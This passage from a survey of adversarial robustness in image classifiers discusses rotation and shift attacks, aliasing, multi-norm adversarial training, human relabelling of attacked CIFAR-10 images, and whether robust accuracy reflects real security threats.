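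They also filled the empty strips with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. The standard CIFAR-10 network did no better, with 5.4% accuracy compared with 8.1% for black strips. (The main results give 2.8% for black strips, and the paper does not explain the difference.) But some of the defence's robustness was specific to the way the training images had been filled in. A network trained on random transformations with black strips had 59.9% accuracy when attacked with black strips and 40.6% with mirrored ones. Training on both kinds gave 57.0% and 52.6% respectively.

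### A visible attack and an incomplete search

Rotating a picture by 30° is a fair attack even though the change is visible, because the norm ball was only meant to preserve the true class, and a cat tilted by 30° is still a cat. Tilted photographs are also common, while pixel patterns computed from a network's gradient do not arise by accident. However, accuracies of 2.8% under 30° rotations and 45.8% under changes of 8/255 should not be compared directly, because the budgets are of very different kinds and nobody has a common scale for them.

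The other weakness is that the grid tests only 775 transformations. A network may classify an image correctly under all of them and still fail at one in between, so accuracy on the grid is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. This hardly matters for undefended CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy on the grid is already only 2.8%. It matters more for defended networks, and most of all on ImageNet, where the five shifts along each axis cover a range of 48 pixels and are 12 pixels apart, so a shift can be 6 pixels from the nearest tested one along each axis. Later work showed that one-pixel shifts can change a network's answer, so the true worst-case accuracy of the best ImageNet network is probably well below 56%.

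### Certificates for rotations and shifts

Like the proofs in the previous section, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) seeks a positive lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Here the bound must hold over all allowed rotations, shifts and scalings.

A grid can give such a bound if we also know how quickly the margin can change. Suppose the margin changes by at most 0.4 per degree of rotation and is at least 0.5 at every tested angle, with tested angles 2° apart. Every angle in the range is within 1° of a tested one, so the margin is at least 0.1 throughout. The hard part is finding a limit on the rate of change that is both correct and small enough to be useful.

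Other verifiers work out which pixel values the transformations can produce and then pass these ranges through the network, as in the previous section. The ranges are wide where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and narrow in plain areas. For example, rotating an image by 1° shifts a pixel that is 15 places from the centre by 0.26 of a pixel. If it lies between a black neighbour and a white one, its value can change by 0.26, or about 67/255. Letting each pixel take any value in its range independently also admits many images that no rotation produces, because a rotation changes all the pixels together.

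In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) enclose the pixel values more tightly. They fit linear bounds to sampled transformations, then split the parameter range into smaller pieces and use limits on the rate of change to ensure the bounds hold between samples. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks, the method settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

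*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) notes that earlier verifiers of this kind computed the pixel ranges too slowly to be used during training. This is a serious limitation because networks usually have to be trained for a proof before a verifier can certify them. Most work at that time used randomised smoothing instead. The voting defence of Engstrom and colleagues is close to smoothing but lacks the calculation that turns a count of votes into a guarantee. Each rotation of a digital image averages neighbouring pixels, so rotating it twice does not give exactly the same picture as rotating it once by the total angle, and a proof has to allow for the difference.

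### Aliasing in convolutional networks

Shifting an image can make a convolutional network misclassify it, which is odd because the network applies the same filters at every position. Shifting the image should only shift each layer's output, and averaging over all positions at the end should remove the shift.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, traced the failure to subsampling. To save computation, many layers keep only every second value of their output. If a filter responds to a feature at exactly one position, that response may be kept when the feature is at an odd position and dropped when it is at an even one. Signal engineers call this aliasing and prevent it by blurring a signal before subsampling it. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, subsamples by a factor of 60, so strict invariance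 holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

Blurring solves the problem in a linear system, but not in a network with ReLUs. The table follows a small example from Azulay and Weiss, in which a single bright spot moves by one place.

| Step | Spot at position 4 | Spot at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
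| Blurred with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value kept | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) |
| 5 subtracted, then ReLU | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 1 0 0 (sum 1) |

Thanks to the blur, the sums still agree after subsampling. The ReLU then removes everything in one case and not in the other. (Azulay and Weiss give the last sum as 6, but a ReLU would pass on only the excess over 5. The sums differ either way.)

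They measured how often a fixed one-pixel shift, not chosen by an attacker, changed a network's answer on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 from one library, the answer changed for 14% of images cropped in the usual way and 29% of images shrunk and placed on a black background. For a ResNet-50 from another library, the figures were 6% and 20%.

Azulay and Weiss found that random crops during training had taught the networks to ignore such shifts, but only in typical pictures. In these, the subject is framed as photographers tend to frame it, for example with a dog's face large and in the middle. The networks' answer almost never changed for test images that closely resembled training images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Networks with added blurring still changed their answer for about 15% of the shrunken images. A network without any subsampling was perfectly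 invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10, at about 80% accuracy, but this approach would take too much computation on large images.

### Newer and larger networks

More data and newer designs have reduced the problem but not removed it. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cropped photographs at slightly different positions, so that pixels leave on one side and new ones enter on the other, as when a camera turns slightly. They counted how many of 1,000 ImageNet images kept their label under the worst shift of a given size. They also tested whether each image's closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class, judged by the network's internal representation, stayed the same.

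| Network | Accuracy | Label kept, 1 pixel | Label kept, 9 pixels | Closest match kept, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 86% | 70% | 46% |
| OpenCLIP | 69% | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| DINOv2 | 84% | 93% | 84% | 62% |
| AFC (designed against aliasing) | 75% | 97% | 88% | 90% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 83% | 99% | 90% | 95% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on huge collections of images, yet a one-pixel shift could still change DINOv2's label for about 7% of images and its closest match for 38%. The 7% is a better guide to practical harm, because a tiny change can alter the closest match when two pictures are almost equally similar to the original. AFC is provably invariant to shifts in which pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other, but real camera movements do not work this way, so the guarantee does not cover them.

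The last row shows a defence by Shifman and Weiss that needs no new training. It scores every possible crop of the photograph with a fixed formula and sends only the highest-scoring crop to the network. Two slightly shifted versions of a photograph have most of their crops in common. If the highest-scoring crop is one of these, the network receives exactly the same pixels both times. Even a formula based on a random filter works, because the choice only has to be consistent. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, at least 91% of images are safe against any one-pixel shift and 42% against any nine-pixel shift. The method can't help against rotations, since a rotated photograph generally has no crop in common with the original.

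Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, are also vulnerable to shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared several transformers on ImageNet under worst-case shifts. A plain transformer lost the most accuracy when the crop moved by whole pixels, but did surprisingly well when it moved by a fraction of a pixel. A transformer redesigned to avoid aliasing did best under both kinds of shift.

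For models that combine images and language, the evidence so far concerns ordinary rotations rather than a search for the worst one. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, applied a fixed set of rotations to images and checked whether the descriptions by Gemma-3, an open model from Google, stayed consistent. It reports that the failures were severe and that fine-tuning on rotated images fully corrected them. On ImageNet, random augmentation hardly helped against the grid, so results on a fixed set of rotations are weak evidence that the tuned model is rotation-invariant. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether such models can tell how far an image has been rotated, which is a different skill because a model could lack it and still recognise the objects in the picture.

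## Where norm distance and visual similarity part

A photograph rotated by 30° lies far outside the usual norm balls, although people give it the same label. Norm balls leave out many other changes that people would ignore. A large enough ball also contains changes that alter what the picture shows. A robust model can therefore fail on images that people find easy, and it can be marked wrong for giving the same answer a person would.

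### How a network can fit one norm

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 withstands changes of up to 0.3 per pixel partly because of three thresholding filters in its first layer. Tramèr and Boneh found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that two of the filters respond only to pixels brighter than 0.3, and the third only to pixels brighter than 0.7. An l_infinity attacker can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower a white one no further than 0.7, so it cannot push either across a threshold.

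Other norms allow larger changes to fewer pixels. An l_2 budget of 2 can turn four pixels from black to white, and an l_1 budget of 10 can turn ten. These changes switch the filters on, but a gradient attack has trouble finding them. The filters have zero slope at a black pixel, so the gradient contains almost no information about which pixels to change. To measure the effect, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design in the same way and attacked it with gradients and with methods that use only the network's predictions.

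| Budget | Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | All attacks | Undefended network, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, 0.3 | 91.1% | 98.5% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| l_1, 10 | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| l_2, 2 | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 8.5% |

The network is about as weak as an undefended one in l_1 and l_2, although it looks fairly robust in all three norms when tested only with gradient attacks. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD to test their own network in l_2 and reported good accuracy even for changes of length 4.5, which was probably far too optimistic. Training on a strong gradient attack can therefore produce gradient masking, at least in norms that the training did not cover.

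Some researchers have called this overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh think the term is a little unfair, since the network does exactly what it was trained to do.

### Attacks on the MNIST network from outside the ball

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their network in a public competition, with changes capped at 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L_1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the cap. Their attack, EAD, adds an l_1 term to Carlini and Wagner's objective and minimises

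c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖_1 + ‖δ‖_2²,

where f is the margin loss. They built the adversarial images against three undefended networks and then tried them on the robust one. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 digits, with average sizes over the successful images. The constant κ is the lead that the wrong class must have in the undefended networks.

| Attack | Success | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
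|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

Sharma and Chen judged from example pictures that EAD barely distorts the digits, whereas PGD covers them in noise. They did not ask people to label the results. An average l_2 change of 4.2 is larger than the l_2 distance of 2.83 between one particular 4 and one particular 9 in MNIST, so some of the attacked digits may well have become ambiguous.

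Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the digit unchanged. They defined the foreground as every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and let the attacker change everything else freely. The 2017 network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle. This attack needed no access to the weights or the training data, and the median number of queries before the network made an error was six.

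A larger norm ball would not solve the problem. Drawing a white line one pixel wide across a black 28-by-28 image changes it by an l_2 distance of √28 ≈ 5.3, nearly twice the distance between that 4 and that 9. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any ball big enough to include their altered digits would also include digits of other classes, so they doubt that further progress inside norm balls will help against such attacks. Their tests cover one small network and one dataset, but the geometric argument does not depend on the network.

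### Why robustness in two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that training on several norms at once can fail to make a model robust to all of them, using the example with one strong feature and many weak ones. A small l_infinity change can shift all the weak features to point to the wrong class, but it can't flip the strong feature. An l_1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it has little effect when spread over thousands of weak features.

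After the l_infinity attack, the strong feature of a class 1 image usually points to class 1 and its weak features to class −1. An image of class −1 looks the same after the l_1 attack, which flips the strong feature and leaves the weak ones unchanged. A classifier can't tell the two images apart, so any label it gives them is right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and their average is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

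The conflict between robustness in different norms is less extreme on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several attacks at once, using either the attack with the highest loss for each image (the "max" method) or all of them (the "avg" method). On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in l_infinity and about 7.8 in l_1, the best network classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks. Networks trained for a single norm reached 71.0% in l_infinity and 66.2% in l_1 against attacks in that norm, so one network could have reached 66.2% under both if the two goals did not conflict.

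The results on MNIST were much worse. Separate networks reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against l_infinity, l_1 and l_2 attacks, but the best combined network reached only 52.4% against all three. It had learned thresholding filters to resist the l_infinity attack, and these masked the gradients that the other two attacks needed during training. The combined networks were therefore training on weak l_1 and l_2 examples, and their loss did not show it.

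### A single attack for three norms

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter merge the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent. At each iteration, it computes the gradient once and finds the best step in each norm. It then projects each candidate onto the ball for its norm and continues from the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore start with a broad, faint change and later switch to changing a few pixels strongly. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

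| Training | Clean | l_infinity, 0.03 | l_2, 0.5 | l_1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l_2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| l_1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

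Robustness to one norm carries over to some norms but not others. Training for l_infinity gives almost as much protection at the l_2 budget as training for l_2 does, but little protection in l_1. An l_1 budget of 12 lets the attacker push at least 12 colour values to their minimum or maximum, while the l_infinity network was trained only on changes of up to 0.03 per value. The network trained only for l_1 failed even against l_1 attacks once the evaluation included gradient-free ones.

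Compared with l_infinity training, training with the merged attack lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points and l_infinity accuracy by 3 points, but raises accuracy against all three attacks from 15.6% to 47.0%. That tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone who cares about more than one norm. Compared with l_2 training, it lowers clean accuracy by 9 points. The accuracies in the l_1 column are probably all too high, because stronger l_1 attacks appeared two years later.

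On MNIST, networks trained with the merged attack reached 58.4% accuracy against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for the max method. The merged attack was also easier to tune, as about 40% of its training runs ended above 50%, while only a tenth of the max runs got above 40%. When Maini and colleagues used only gradient attacks, nearly all the networks scored above 50% whatever the training method, so the differences appeared mainly under a gradient-free attack.

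Simple combinations run one attack per norm, so the computation grows with the number of norms. The merged attack computes one gradient per step regardless of the number of norms, plus a forward pass for each candidate. Neither approach trains the network against perturbations outside the chosen norm balls, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on all three to withstand a line drawn across a digit.

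### Noise, blur and weather

Cameras produce many changes that no attacker has chosen. To test for these, researchers apply common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow to ordinary test images at several strengths. Most of these corruptions immediately move an image outside the norm ball. Halving the contrast moves a white pixel from 1 to 0.75, or 64 levels out of 255. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours changes a black pixel at a sharp edge by a third of the range, or 85 levels. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight levels, so robust accuracy does not directly measure resistance to either effect.

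Yin and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that adversarial training helps against corruptions made up of fine detail, such as noise, but hurts against smooth, large-scale ones, such as fog and reduced contrast. The reason may be that training on PGD examples teaches a network to ignore fine patterns and rely on broad ones, which fog and low contrast disturb. Tramèr and Boneh cite two earlier benchmarks in which no classifier did best on every corruption. An average over corruptions can therefore hide a serious loss on one of them.

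A high score in one norm is also weak evidence of robustness to any other kind of change, including attacks not used in training and natural changes such as weather. The l_infinity network in the last table scored 50.7% in its own norm but 16.0% in l_1, and PGD training gave networks almost no extra robustness to rotations.

### Budgets that reach other images

The ball can also be too large to preserve visual similarity. At an l_infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than always giving the most common label.

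Sharma and Chen observed something close to this when they retrained the MNIST network at larger budgets. At 0.3 it reached 98.2% clean accuracy and 91.1% under PGD. At 0.4 both figures dropped to 11.35%, exactly the share of 1s among the test digits, so the network was evidently classifying every digit as 1. No method could have done better at 0.5 or above, but the collapse at 0.4 was avoidable, because black pixels stay at or below 0.4 and white ones at or above 0.6, and a threshold at 0.5 still recovers a pure black and white digit. Tjeng and colleagues had a network, trained by a different method, with a true robust accuracy of 51% at that budget.

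Perturbations can change an image's true class well before they are large enough to turn every image grey. The midpoint between the 4 and the 9 that are 2.83 apart in l_2 is 1.41 from each, so it lies inside both balls at the budget of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh, and later Maini and colleagues, used on MNIST. Whatever label a network assigns to the midpoint, it is wrong for at least one of the two digits under the test, so no network can score perfectly on that pair. Mądry and colleagues noticed the problem in their own l_2 tests, where some of the altered digits could have confused people too.

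### Invariance attacks

If a change within the norm bound turns a 4 into a 9, a network that still answers "4" is wrong, but the standard test counts it as robust. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) builds attacks that exploit this failure. An invariance attacker looks for a small change that makes people see a different digit without changing the model's answer, whereas an ordinary attacker looks for one that changes the model's answer but that people ignore.

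A grey line of brightness 0.3 on a black background is easy to see, and in the right place it can close a gap in a digit and suggest a different one. The thresholding filters output zero for every pixel of that line. The network has learned in training to discard changes of this size, even when they affect which digit a person sees.

According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, defences against ordinary adversarial examples make networks more vulnerable to invariance attacks. These attacks also work on networks with certificates. If the certified ball contains an image that people put in another class, the certificate in effect proves that the network misclassifies that image.

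How easily a perturbation within the budget can change an image's true class depends on the dataset. MNIST budgets are unusually large, which leaves more room for such changes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an attacker can't draw a high-contrast new object over the old one, but the images are tiny and some are hard to recognise even before they are perturbed.

### Human accuracy on AutoAttack images

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether CIFAR-10 images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255 still match their labels. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

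On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption. The human figure of 90.46% is very close to the ceiling of about 90% that the team's scaling laws predicted for networks, and the team takes this as a sign that the ceiling comes from the images.

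The team called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network chose the same wrong class as most of the labellers, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

I would treat the 90% as a rough estimate. Three people from one team are a small and unusual sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 remaining images. The three also scored roughly 89% on the unaltered versions of the images they were shown, about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions, so about a third of the 9.5-point shortfall from 100% is not due to AutoAttack. However, the attack was designed to fool a network. One designed to fool these three people might have succeeded more often, so the 90% doesn't measure human robustness in the sense used for networks.

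The number of invalid images also depends on which network the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. As networks become more robust, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be on images that people also misread. That share was already 28% for the network Bartoldson and colleagues studied.

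### Robust models and human categories

If attacks on robust networks mislead people, the networks may divide images into classes much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images that two robust networks classify differently.

One study used four ImageNet networks trained against changes of up to 4/255, two convolutional and two transformers, with accuracies of 42% to 62% under AutoAttack. For each pair of networks, the researchers chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then ran a search that adjusted the input of an image generator until one network confidently assigned the image to the first class and the other to the second. The search used only the networks' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. The generator kept the images fairly natural, whereas earlier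 searches over raw pixels had often produced pictures that people couldn't recognise.

The 1,008 images covered six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, with three images for each combination. Sixty participants each judged 168 images by choosing between the two classes, and every image received ten judgements.

| Comparison | Agreement with individual participants |
|---|---|
| Four networks, on images made to split them | 48.6–51.3% |
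| The same four, on images made with other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 60.7–73.2% |
| One participant with another | 81.3% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the networks than it appears, because its four figures have to average 50%. Two networks disagree on each image, so every participant agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown that people consistently sided with one network, but it didn't. Reznik and colleagues simulated such a network and found that it would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The near-even split also held for images on which all ten participants agreed, so unclear pictures don't explain it.

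The results from the 17 other networks are stronger evidence, because nobody had designed the images to fool those networks. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, 14 percentage points less than participants agreed with one another. More robust networks did not agree with participants noticeably more often than less robust ones.

These results don't count against the networks' robustness inside the norm ball, because the generated images lie outside the balls around training photographs, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain the network's answer. The study also had no ordinary networks for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the robust networks closer to people, only that they still differ.

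### Evidence that robust training brings models closer to people

Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that the loss gradient of a robust network, displayed as an image, tends to follow the edges and shapes of the object, while that of an ordinary network looks like noise. Large adversarial changes against a robust network also tend to make the image look like the class the network switches to.

The linear model from the discussion of FGSM may explain this. Its worst-case loss contains the term ε‖w‖_1, so every nonzero weight reduces the model's margin under attack. If a pixel predicts the class only weakly, its weight takes away more margin than it adds, and training on this loss pushes that weight towards zero. The gradient of a linear model's score is its weight vector, so the gradient becomes concentrated on the pixels that best predict the class.

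In earlier behavioural experiments by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people saw images that an ordinary network and a robust one classified differently, and their answers tended to match the robust network's. Reznik and colleagues also cite experiments in which images optimised on robust networks changed people's answers as intended, and others in which such images changed the responses of neurons in monkeys. One recent study found that images optimised on robust networks controlled neurons more strongly than images optimised on ordinary ones.

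The two sets of findings are consistent. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on many patterns that people can't see, which makes its gradients easier to read and its mistakes more like human ones. It doesn't determine how the network distinguishes a lion from a race car in images far from the training set. Readable gradients are therefore decent evidence of which features a network uses on images close to a photograph, but they don't reliably show how it will classify images further away.

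### Perceptual distances as a replacement

Norms are a poor match for human vision, so one alternative is to limit the attacker with a measure that matches it better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. LPIPS and DISTS compare the activations that two images produce inside a trained network.

Perceptual measures such as LPIPS and DISTS pick up differences that norms miss. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that are all equally far from an original in l_2, although some look nearly identical to it and others look badly damaged. Shirian and colleagues found that for some l_1 attacks on ImageNet, capping the change to any single value lowered both the LPIPS and the DISTS distance, although the l_1 budget stayed the same. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained networks against attacks limited by LPIPS and reported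 that this also protected against several kinds of attack not used in training, which is more than training in a single norm usually achieves.

However, perceptual distance has a basic weakness as a new definition of the allowed changes, because it measures how different two images look, while the test depends on whether they show the same thing. A thick line across a 4 makes it look very different but leaves it a 4, while a short stroke at the top changes little but makes it a 9. A limit loose enough to allow the line probably allows the stroke too. A better distance would reduce the number of such cases, but no single threshold is likely to remove them all.

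LPIPS and DISTS also depend on neural networks, which have adversarial examples too. An attacker who optimises against the measure may find a change that scores as tiny but that people notice at once. These measures also make computation harder. Projecting onto an l_infinity ball means clipping each value, but there is no formula for the nearest image within a given LPIPS distance, and a certificate would have to cover the distance network as well as the classifier. Human judgement varies too, because whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and how hard they try, as Gilmer and colleagues point out.

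Perceptual distances therefore seem more useful for generating varied training examples, or as a second measurement alongside the norm, than for defining what counts as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the norm ball and dropping the images that an attack can make invalid. Without those 727 images, their network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. This addresses changes that alter the class, but not harmless changes that fall outside the ball. It also requires people to inspect the attacked images, which norm balls were meant to avoid, and an attack on a different network may make different images invalid.

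## What robust accuracy says about security and reliability

Researchers usually cite security as the motivation for defences against small perturbations. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty papers on such defences and found that nearly all assumed the same attacker, who receives a random image from the dataset and can alter it only within a norm ball around it. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers face these limits but found none.

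### Five kinds of attacker

They sort attackers by what they are free to submit, from the tightest limit to none at all.

| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
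| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| No limit | Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Someone pirating a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original for a person to compare them with.

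Stealth often helps an attacker, because an unnoticed attack is easier to deny and works for longer. But Gilmer and colleagues found no case where the attacker needed it. If a defence stops only invisible changes, the attacker can still make a visible one or start from a different image.

The usual motivating example is a stop sign altered so subtly that people still read it correctly but a self-driving car does not. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and works against every model. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Even Carlini and colleagues, who defend research on norm balls in their 2019 evaluation guide, concede there that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

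Other attack scenarios have similar problems. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person reviewing the photograph can still read the plate. A spray that overexposes the plate would defeat both the camera and the reviewer. Someone might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but the bank will reverse the payment once a teller looks at the image, and an ordinary forgery is more likely to fool the teller.

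This part of the argument rests on a search that found no examples, so a good example could overturn it. Evidence from network intrusion detection supports it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Outsiders can't see such a detector's weights and usually can't query it, and simple blind changes to the traffic are far easier to make. The lack of evidence is only moderately informative, though, because a successful evasion may leave no trace.

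### The test-set attack

The simplest way to make a classifier err is to submit ordinary, unperturbed images until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test-set attack. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes the attack more effective.

The wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training for robustness. An attacker who submits ten random, unperturbed images would therefore find at least one error 39% of the time against the ordinary network and 74% of the time against the PGD-trained one.

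Better training has since narrowed the difference in clean accuracy, but it has not reduced the ratio of errors. The PGD-trained network of 2017 made 2.6 times as many errors as its ordinary counterpart. The 2025 vision transformer, with 95.8% clean accuracy, makes about eight times as many as the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5%. The second comparison is less favourable to the robustly trained network because the best ordinary networks also differ in design and training data.

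Gilmer and colleagues also discuss an artificial high-dimensional dataset for which earlier work had proved a tight link between test error and robustness in l_2. Networks trained on it were already almost as robust as their error rate allowed, so only a lower error rate could have made them much more robust. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the network misclassified fewer than one input in a hundred million. Nobody has shown such a tight link for photographs, and PGD training, which raises both robustness and test error, suggests that the link does not hold there.

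The test-set attack helps only an attacker who can use any error and choose the input freely. A thief who has to pass for a particular employee gains nothing from an unrelated error, and an attacker gets only one try on a website that bans users after one forbidden upload. Errors also differ in severity, since losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one advertisement through. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask developers to say which inputs they expect and how much each kind of error matters.

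### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how to count errors. They argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the input space. He replied that volume is usually irrelevant. FGSM produces a single point for each image, so its outputs together fill no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify most of them. Security depends on whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against other models.

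Goodfellow developed this view in *A Research Agenda* (2019), which concerns attackers who find one mistake and exploit it repeatedly. He argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" for them, even if it makes random choices. As a remedy, he proposed a model that keeps changing its decision rule while in use, probably combined with other measures such as limits on access, but he had no complete solution.

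The argument supports studying adversarial examples, but it also weakens the case for using robust accuracy to measure security. Suppose a network has a robust accuracy of 75%. An attacker who can choose the image needs about four tries to find one with an adversarial example, and can then submit the same altered file repeatedly and succeed every time. The attacker would fail 75% of the time only if each attempt had to use a new random image.

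In the standard test the attacker moves last, but in spam filtering the two sides keep taking turns, so the defender can retrain on earlier attacks. A model that fails the standard test may still be useful there if each new attack takes more effort to find than to block.

### When a robust model is the better choice

Goodfellow thought it too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers who use norm-bounded changes, then

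overall accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack.

Take the two networks of 2017, with 45.8% under attack for the PGD-trained one and 0% for the ordinary one. (The ordinary network kept 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD, but stronger attacks generally leave nothing.)

| Share of inputs attacked | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 85.2% |
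| 15% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| 30% | 66.6% | 74.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 45.8% |

Compared with an ordinary network, the PGD-trained network is 7.9 points less accurate on clean inputs and 45.8 points more accurate on attacked ones. The two networks therefore have equal overall accuracy when the share of inputs that are attacked, q, is 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8) = 14.7%. Few systems are attacked that often. For the 2025 transformer and the best ordinary networks, the same calculation gives 3.7/(3.7 + 75.0) = 4.7%, if the ordinary networks again score zero under attack.

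These thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the gain in accuracy under attack is multiplied by k, and the threshold for the 2017 networks becomes 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8k). It falls to 1.7% for k = 10 and to 0.17% for k = 100. A bank that loses far more to a fraudster than to a misread form could sensibly prefer the robust network even if attacks are rare.

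A second assumption is that attackers stay inside the norm ball. An attacker who finds small pixel changes blocked can switch to another kind of change, such as rotating or shifting the image. Under the grid of rotations and shifts described earlier, an l_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network was only 3.2 points more accurate than an ordinary one, and it was 12.4 points less accurate on clean images. The robust network therefore has higher overall accuracy only if attackers using rotations and shifts send more than 79% of all inputs.

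### A threshold that rested on a weak attack

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a version of this calculation for ImageNet from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). The defence in that paper trains on a mixture of clean and PGD examples and adds a penalty when an image and its altered copy produce different logits. The paper reports 72% accuracy on clean images and 27.9% under white-box attack at a budget of 16/255. The same training without the penalty reached 3.9% under attack. According to the reproduced graph, the defence was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Plain PGD training on the same mixture was never the best choice.

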